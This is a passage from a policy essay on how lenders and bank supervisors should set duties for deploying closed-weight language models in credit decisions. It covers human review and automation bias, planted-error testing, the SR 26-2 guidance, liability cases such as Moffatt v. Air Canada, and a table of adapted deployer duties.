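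Reviewing fewer applications may work better. Suppose the lender can pick out 2,000 applications that contain 300 of the 500 errors, for instance by choosing those where the model's answer changes when the lender repeats the query, or differs from a scorecard's result. At the original rates, officers fix 120 errors and add 34. This leaves 414 wrong decisions and takes a fifth of the work.

The totals also don't show which applicants the errors affect. The 190 new errors are on applications that the model had judged correctly, and officers may make them more often for some groups than for others. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which a score did not improve the accuracy of people's decisions and, in some conditions, widened the racial disparity in them. The lender should count overrides and also compare their rates between groups.

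### Designs that make review more useful

An officer who decides before seeing the recommendation can't simply copy it. The physicians in the dermatology study worked in this order, but they still abandoned right answers when the sources looked convincing. The lender can also send every disagreement to a second officer, who sees both views without knowing which came from the model. If an officer decides every application from scratch, the model saves no work, so this approach best suits disputed or borderline cases.

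The lender can measure how vigilant its officers are by planting errors. It takes old applications whose outcomes are settled, attaches recommendations it knows to be wrong, and mixes them into the normal queue. If officers catch 40 out of 100, their true detection rate is probably between 30% and 50%. Planted errors should resemble the model's real ones, since an officer who spots an absurd income figure may still miss a payslip from the wrong month. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends using known-wrong cases in training too.

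Override rates are easy to record but hard to interpret. In the example above, nearly half of the officers' overrides are mistakes, even though their override rate of 3.9% looks reasonable. If tests show that the model makes errors, a rate close to zero probably means that officers are approving whatever they see. To interpret any other rate, somebody has to recheck a sample of the overrides.

The time reviewers have for each case limits what they can catch. The court attorneys who review default judgments in Los Angeles have about four minutes per case to check more than a dozen requirements, in files that average 55 pages. Worledge and colleagues examined 92 requests for judgment and found major defects in six, all of which the court had granted. The students in the experiment had up to ten minutes and a checklist, so a busy office may do worse than they did. Officers also need to know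 that an override won't count against them, for example by lowering the number of applications they complete.

Warnings about individual cases seem promising. In the trial *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians worked with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, half of which were deliberately wrong. One group also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings from three other language models. That group scored 7.6 points higher than the other, though the trial can't separate the effect of the light from that of the accuracy figure. A lender could build a similar light from its own checks, but it would miss any error that all the models share, such as a bias about names.

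### Review as an appeal

Review after a complaint is more promising than routine review, because the person complaining can supply evidence the model never had. The Colorado Department of Law's August draft gives the example of a landlord who declined to renew a tenant's lease after an automated system counted violations of the rental agreement. The tenant had proof that investigators had found them not at fault for some of the violations. Rerunning the system without that proof would be useless, so the reviewer has to consider the proof directly, which requires no knowledge of the model's weights.

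Appeals also make review more effective if people with a good case are more likely to complain. Suppose 200 of 1,000 appealed refusals are wrong. If officers reverse wrong and correct refusals at the same rates as before, 40% and 2%, the number of wrong decisions would fall from 200 to 136.

Under the draft, the reviewer should, where feasible, be someone who did not make the original decision and does not work under the person who did. The reviewer would not be allowed to use the automated system for help. The deployer would have to reply within 45 days with reasons specific to the evidence, and keep a record of the reviewer's training, the times of the review and a written justification.

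Another example in the draft suits language models less well. A shop refuses someone a credit card, and the reviewer confirms the refusal after checking only that the system worked properly and that the applicant's credit score was below the limit. This check is reasonable when there is a fixed limit. But nobody has specified how a language model should weigh an application, so "working properly" has no clear meaning for it, and the lender's reviewer should decide the case again from the documents.

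Even when a review changes nothing, the applicant gets an answer from a person who has read the file, can give reasons and had the power to decide otherwise. Accuracy figures do not measure this benefit. But it doesn't answer Green's objection, because a lender could use the same officer's review to legitimize a model it never tested. An officer with four minutes per file and no reliable account of the principal factors has little real control over the outcome, so most of the responsibility for a bad decision belongs to the managers who chose the model and set the workload.

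## How should deployers' duties change when inspection is limited?

A deployer that can't inspect a model should have to demonstrate how the model behaves in the work the deployer uses it for. The deployer should also not let the model settle decisions that the deployer must give someone reasons for. Bank supervisors have long dealt with this problem, because banks were buying models they couldn't fully examine well before language models existed. In 2026, American supervisors loosened their guidance on such models and excluded language models from it.

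### From SR 11-7 to SR 26-2

In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on model risk, the risk of losses from relying on a model that is wrong or misused. Bankers call it SR 11-7, its Federal Reserve number. The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* traces the guidance to the 2008 financial crisis, before which institutions had relied on models that underestimated how badly markets could fall together.

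Under SR 11-7, banks were to review every model at least once a year, including those they bought. *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), a comparison of the old and new texts by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, says that banks using a vendor's model were expected to obtain evidence of how the vendor had developed it, validate it independently, and have a plan in case the supply failed. The old guidance was formally non-binding, but its text tied these steps to "supervisory expectations", so banks could not be sure what would happen if they departed from it.

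The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2) replaced earlier guidance on 17 April 2026. It still covers vendor models, but acknowledges that a bank may never receive the vendor's code, data or methodology. The bank should still understand the model's design and development data as well as it can, and compare the model's outputs with what later happens. If evaluating the theory behind a model is impractical, the bank can use interpretability measures or benchmark the model against others. For example, a bank with a boosted-tree model that nobody can interpret could compare its outputs with those of a scorecard. Benchmarking is a sensible response to opacity because it needs only inputs and outputs.

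The new guidance is looser in other respects. It sets no interval for validation and does not explicitly call for contingency plans for vendor models. The agencies expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They promise not to criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices and violations of law. The OCC bulletin announcing the change, *Model Risk Management* (2026), also withdrew the OCC's 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models.

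A footnote in the guidance excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that take actions as well as producing text) because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks must choose controls for these systems under their general risk management. Oddly, if a large bank uses a language model to extract facts from applications and a scorecard to weigh them, the guidance probably covers the scorecard, whose arithmetic anyone can check, but does not cover the language model.

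There was a workable alternative to the exclusion. Six months earlier, the Consumer Bankers Association (2025), a trade group, had asked for clarifications to the 2011 guidance but called it an effective foundation for managing model risk, even as banks adopted AI.

### What supervisors have done since

The agencies said in April that they would "in the near future" issue a request for information on model risk, covering generative and agentic AI in particular. Regulators use such requests to collect evidence and opinions before they decide what to write. They do not appear to have issued this one yet.

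In June, PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that questions about AI had become part of routine bank examinations. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that state agencies supervise about 79% of American banks, and that in September their umbrella group published questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use.

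The OCC followed on 4 November with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its own examiners. "Super intelligence" is the term a recent executive order adopted for what the government used to call AI. The framework applies mainly to generative and agentic systems, and the uses it lists include credit decisions. But according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), it sets no expectations for banks, and the OCC does not expect them to assess themselves against it. Banks can therefore read what examiners may ask, but they cannot tell from the framework which answers would be adequate.

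Another proposal may matter more to a bank that rents a model over an API. Four federal agencies have drafted guidance on managing suppliers and other third parties, with comments open until 16 December, according to Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). It would also be non-binding. None of this applies to a lender that is neither a bank nor a credit union, though it must still give applicants accurate reasons.

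By contrast, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's financial regulator, proposed guidelines in November 2025 on AI risk for all financial institutions that expressly cover generative AI and AI agents. Each institution would keep an inventory of its AI uses and rate each use by its impact, its complexity and how heavily the institution relies on it. Uses with higher ratings would need stricter controls in areas such as testing, human oversight and suppliers. When MAS reviewed banks' practices in 2024, it found that some ran extra tests to compensate for what their suppliers would not disclose.

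MAS guidelines are not law either, but ignoring them counts against an institution when MAS assesses its risk. The draft allowed a twelve-month transition after the final version is issued, and the final wording may differ. The draft shows that a regulator can cover language models before anyone can explain them, by setting duties on inventories, tests and suppliers that a bank can carry out now.

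### A ban, or better evidence?

People who accept that deployers can't see inside these models disagree about how deployers' duties should change. Some would ban opaque models from serious decisions. Others would accept evidence of how a model behaves instead of an explanation, shift duties to developers, make deployers pay for harm regardless of what they could have known, or wait for better tools.

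Rudin's proposed ban would apply only where an interpretable model performs equally well. In 2017 the AI Now Institute, a research group, went further, recommending that government agencies responsible for criminal justice, health care, welfare and education stop using black-box systems altogether. A ban is easier to enforce than a duty to explain, because a regulator only has to establish which kind of model an organisation uses, whereas a duty to explain requires someone to judge whether thousands of explanations are true.

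A ban on opaque models would rule out some useful work that no interpretable model can do. A scorecard, for example, can't process a scanned payslip or a letter in Portuguese. A ban may also hold models to a standard that loan officers don't meet.

Rudin's side can answer both points by banning the language model from one role instead of banning it entirely. The model may read the payslip, where an employee can check the result, but may not weigh the facts. A lender can bind an officer to written criteria and question the officer about a particular file. Even a narrow ban leads to more wrong refusals when the model weighs the facts better than the scorecard does. If the model wrongly refuses 20 applicants in every thousand and the scorecard 21, a regulator has to decide whether accurate reasons for everyone who is refused justify one more wrong refusal per thousand. They seem to when the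 gap is that small, but they may not if the scorecard wrongly refuses 40.

The American Bankers Association wants regulators to evaluate a model's outcomes and not just its technical details, according to *The ABA's Vision for AI Risk Management*, a summary by the advisory firm Wolf & Company. The philosopher Alex John London made a strong argument for this view in 2019, writing about medicine. Doctors were right to prescribe aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because they had good evidence that it worked. Convincing medical theories, meanwhile, have often turned out to be wrong. By the same reasoning, a paired test on 2,000 loan applications is better evidence about bias than a description of the model's architecture.

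A drug trial records what happened to everyone in it, but a lender sees outcomes only for the people it approved. Suppose 1,000 people apply, the lender approves the 700 the model recommends, and 2% of those default. The model looks excellent, even if 200 of the 300 rejected applicants would have repaid. SR 26-2 advises checking outputs against outcomes, but this check cannot show whether a refusal was a mistake.

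The lender can approve a few of the applicants it would have refused, chosen at random, to see how many repay. If it lends to 30 of the 300, about ten will default. At a loss of $6,000 each, the experiment costs $60,000, less the interest the other 20 pay. A large bank could afford that occasionally. It would have to make sure that the borrowers could manage the repayments, since a default hurts them too.

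A second objection, which is harder to answer, is that evidence about a thousand applicants doesn't explain why one of them was refused. *Transparency in Generative AI Systems* (Smith and Luka, 2026), a guide for managers, describes the launch of the Apple Card in 2019, when spouses who shared their finances got very different credit limits. Many customers concluded that the system discriminated against women, and Apple and its partner Goldman Sachs could not justify the results to them. More than a year later, New York's financial regulator reported that it had analysed data on nearly 400,000 applicants and found no unlawful discrimination, though it criticised the companies' transparency and customer service. The analysis resolved the legal question but could not explain why a particular customer's limit was low.

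Behavioural evidence can therefore replace an explanation of the model, which few applicants want. The lender still has to get the reasons for a decision from another source, such as a scorecard or an officer who applies written criteria.

### Developers or deployers?

The American Bankers Association also wants AI rules to cover third-party providers. In a letter to the Financial Stability Board, an international body, it supported model cards and system cards as aids to banks' checks on suppliers. The ABA Banking Journal (2026) reports that, on the related subject of the firms that run banks' account systems, the association has asked for shared standards for those checks and for regulators to examine more service providers directly. Banks also want limits on their duty to supervise their suppliers' suppliers, according to a Consumer Bankers Association (2026) report on an industry roundtable.

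The main argument for moving duties from deployers to developers is that it would avoid duplicated work. If 1,000 banks use the same model, each now has to ask the developer the same questions, and most have too little bargaining power to get answers. One examiner with access to the developer's records could answer them for all the banks. The developer is also the only party that can repair the model.

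Bank associations would like banks to have fewer duties. Smith and Luka put more responsibility on deployers, arguing that they remain substantially responsible for the system they build around a model even if they have little control over the model itself. Google, a developer, funded their guide. Both sides are partly right, whatever their interests. No developer can measure how a model performs with a particular lender's prompt, applicants and overworked officers, so deployers could easily use a developer's certificate as an excuse for not checking.

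Duties are better divided by who can carry them out. The developer should be responsible for version changes, hidden instructions and the failures it knows about. The lender should be responsible for accuracy on its own applications and for how its staff use the output. When the developer won't answer a question, the lender should have to record the refusal and restrict its use of the model accordingly, so that lenders don't gain by picking the most secretive supplier.

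### Liability for what nobody could see

Another approach is to focus less on what deployers know and make them pay when something goes wrong. The usual example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024. After a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It also linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which did not allow such claims after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

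Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told people. The tribunal took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, called it "a remarkable submission", and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. The airline had supplied no information about how the chatbot worked, but the tribunal only had to compare the chatbot's answer with the airline's policy.

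The decision is narrower than people sometimes suggest. The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation because Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to ensure that the chatbot was accurate, so a company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might have had a defence. The ruling also doesn't bind other courts, and a wrong statement about a published policy is much easier to prove than a wrong refusal of credit.

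The legal scholar Anat Lior went further in 2020 and argued for treating AI like an employee. Employers pay for many of their employees' wrongs even if they chose and supervised them carefully. The economist Steven Shavell made an argument in 1980 that explains why this could be useful when care is hard to judge. Under a negligence rule, a company that takes reasonable care pays nothing for the harm it causes, so it has no reason to consider whether to do the activity at all. Suppose a model saves the lender $2 on each of 50,000 applications a year, or $100,000. It also wrongly refuses 150 more people than officers would have, and they lose an average of $1,000 each, or $150,000 in total. If the lender tested the model with reasonable care, it keeps the $100,000 under negligence law, even though applicants lose more than it gains. If it had to pay for the harm, it would stop using the model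 or find a better design.

Deployers reply that they would be paying for defects they could neither see nor repair. The *American Banker* article reports that vendors' contracts cap liability at twelve months of fees, and that since January insurers have been able to use standard wording to exclude generative AI from general liability policies. If the lender in the example pays its supplier $30,000 a year, it could recover at most a fifth of the $150,000. A large bank can absorb the rest, but a small lender may not be able to. That is a reason to let deployers recover more from developers who concealed a known defect, but not to leave the loss with applicants, who had even less say in the choice of model.

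A bigger weakness is that most of the harm would never reach a court. Someone who is refused a three-year, $12,000 loan at 10% interest and borrows elsewhere at 12% pays about $400 more. Few people would sue over that, and fewer could prove that the refusal was wrong. Liability would deter careless lenders only if applicants knew that a model was involved and if missing records counted against the lender. Even then, compensation would not help an applicant learn what to correct before applying again. Liability works better as a backstop to the other duties than as a replacement for them.

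### Should regulators wait?

American bank supervisors have, in effect, chosen to wait. They have signalled that generative AI is changing too fast for definitive guidance to be practical, according to Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*. Waiting has some merit, because a detailed rule can outlive the technology it was written for. A duty to supply Shapley values or the model's written reasoning would have written into law methods that later research showed to be unreliable. The *American Banker* article criticises the agencies but agrees that applying SR 11-7 rigidly to language models was slowing careful use of them.

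Stanley objects that banks still face the risks in the meantime. The article similarly distinguishes between removing a framework that doesn't fit and removing it without replacing it. Harker (2026) argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already have tools they can use. Pape (2026) reports in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* that state attorneys general want Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies.

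There is also no clear point at which to stop waiting. The agencies had already asked for information about banks' use of AI in 2021, and the lobby group BPI (2021) replied that AI "is a technology like any other". Two of the leading interpretability teams have since given up on a complete account of how a model works. It is reasonable to wait before writing rules that depend on reading a model's internals. Rules that rely on paired tests, fixed versions and written lending criteria need not wait, because these measures are already available and people are already applying for loans.

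### Can anyone owe an explanation that nobody can give?

Business groups complain that a duty to explain opaque models amounts to a ban on using them. The complaint rests on an old ethical principle that nobody can have a duty to do the impossible. The argument is that since even the developer can't reliably name the main factors behind a model's recommendation, a lender using the model can't owe applicants that information, and a law that demands it punishes the lender for the limits of current science.

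The principle is sound, but it doesn't apply to the lender's duty. American credit law requires a lender to give reasons for refusing credit, not to explain its model. A lender can do this by deciding on grounds it can state, and the duty became impossible to meet only when the lender let the model decide.

A similar excuse failed in the contract case *Maritime National Fish v. Ocean Trawlers* (1935). A company had hired a trawler that it could use for fishing only with a government licence. It applied for licences for five ships, received three, and used them for other ships. It then argued that it need not pay for the hired trawler because using it had become illegal. The Privy Council, then Canada's highest court of appeal, held that the company had to pay because its own choice had left that ship without a licence. The case is only an analogy, since a duty to give reasons comes from statute,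 not contract, but the lender's excuse has the same flaw.

This answer assumes the lender had an alternative. In ordinary consumer credit it did, because lenders have used scorecards for decades. The answer is much weaker when a hospital uses an opaque model that finds tumours better than any readable method. Giving up the model would harm the patients the hospital owes an explanation, and most of them would probably prefer the better diagnosis. The hospital can still owe them honesty about what it doesn't know, evidence of how often the model is right, and a doctor who takes responsibility for the treatment.

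The answer also assumes that the deployer knew what it was choosing. A small lender might buy "application software" without learning that an integrator had built a language model into it. Saying that this lender chose opacity would be harsh. But the lender could have asked whether the software contained a language model before buying it, and any lender can meet a duty to ask.

### Adapted duties for the lender

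The table applies this to a lender that uses a closed-weight model. Each row starts with something supervisors or courts have traditionally expected and ends with records an examiner could ask to see.

| Traditional duty | Knowledge it assumed | Does the lender have it? | Adapted duty | Evidence that the lender met it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check that the model's design is sound | The theory, code and development data | No | Show that the model is worth using for this task | A comparison with a scorecard on the same past loans, with the reasons for the choice |
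| Validate the model before use | How accurate it is on cases like the lender's | Yes, after testing | Test it on the lender's own applications, in the exact setup that staff will use | The cases, the agreed answers, and an upper bound on the failure rate overall and for small groups |
| Keep prohibited factors out | A fixed list of inputs | No, because a letter can reveal almost anything | Measure whether names, nationality or imperfect English change the output | Paired tests, with the number of pairs and the changes in each direction |
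| Give the principal reasons | How much each factor contributed | Not reliably | Decide by a scorecard or written criteria, and state the reasons actually applied | The calculation or the officer's worksheet, kept with the letter |
| Review the model every year | When it last changed | Partly | Fix the version by contract, watch for silent changes and retest after any change | Version records, monitoring results and dated retests |
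| Check the vendor | How the vendor built and tested the model | Partly | Ask specific questions, limit use where answers are missing, and prepare a fallback | The questions and replies, the resulting limits, and a trial run of the fallback |
| Have a competent person challenge the output | An understanding of how the model reached it | No | Give reviewers the original documents and enough time | The share of planted errors that reviewers caught, and rechecked samples of their overrides |

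Some of the adapted duties are at least as good as the originals. A lender that tests the model on its own applications learns more about the model's accuracy than it would from the vendor's development papers. Other adapted duties are worse, because paired tests find only the influences that somebody thought to test, whereas the owner of a scorecard can list every input. An examiner should not treat the two as equivalent, and a lender that relies on paired tests should have less freedom in how it uses the model.

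The last column is meant to stop deployers from offering paperwork in place of evidence. The *American Banker* article points out that a policy against unapproved tools is only an instruction, and that governance requires auditable evidence that people follow it. A lender could not satisfy any row by stating that "the model undergoes regular bias testing", but could do so with a spreadsheet showing 2,000 pairs, with 60 changes against one group and 30 against the other. The lender would then also have to act on the result.

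### A drafting assistant and a credit decision

Few uses of a language model justify all seven rows. The OCC (2026) suggests classifying uses by their possible consequences, the amount of agency the bank delegates and the degree of human oversight. By that standard, a simple program that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff write internal drafts. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists reversibility and explainability among the other factors.

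Suppose the lender uses the same closed-weight model for two jobs.

| | Drafting internal emails | Recommending whether to lend |
|---|---|---|
| Who would notice an error? | The employee who reads the draft | Possibly nobody |
| Can the lender undo it? | Yes, before sending | It can reverse the refusal, but the applicant may have lost the purchase |
| Testing before use | A few dozen typical drafts | At least 1,000 applications, plus paired tests |
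| Records | Approved uses and the model version | Every input and output, the version, and the reasons for the decision |
| Notice | Tell staff what the tool is bad at | Tell applicants that a model takes part |
| After a silent change | Ask staff to report problems | Pause recommendations and retest |

The opacity is the same in both columns, but it matters less for the emails because the employee can judge a draft by reading it, without knowing how the model produced it. The OCC used AI in the same way. It disclosed that it had prepared its framework with AI's help and that a human had reviewed, edited and approved the content, which is about as much as a reader of the framework needs to know.

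A mistaken decision can be reversed only if someone notices the mistake. If a refusal letter gives no reasons that the applicant can check, a mistaken refusal is unlikely to be reversed in practice. Giving accurate reasons therefore lowers the stakes of a decision as well as satisfying the law.

Small errors can also add up. A chatbot that misquotes a fee by $5 to 200,000 customers costs them $1 million, though no customer would bother to complain. The lender should multiply the harm per case by the number of cases before it calls a use low-risk.

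Staff may also start using a model for tasks it was not deployed to do. An employee who has found the drafting assistant reliable may ask it to write a refusal letter, and the model may then give reasons that nobody used in the decision. Another may paste in an application and ask for a summary, which the loan officer then relies on. According to Morrison Foerster, a bank may document what a system is for, what it is not for and what data it may access, both before deployment and after any material change. For the drafting assistant, the most important rule in that document would be that staff may not use it for anything that affects whether an applicant gets a loan. The lender should check its logs every month to see whether staff follow that rule.
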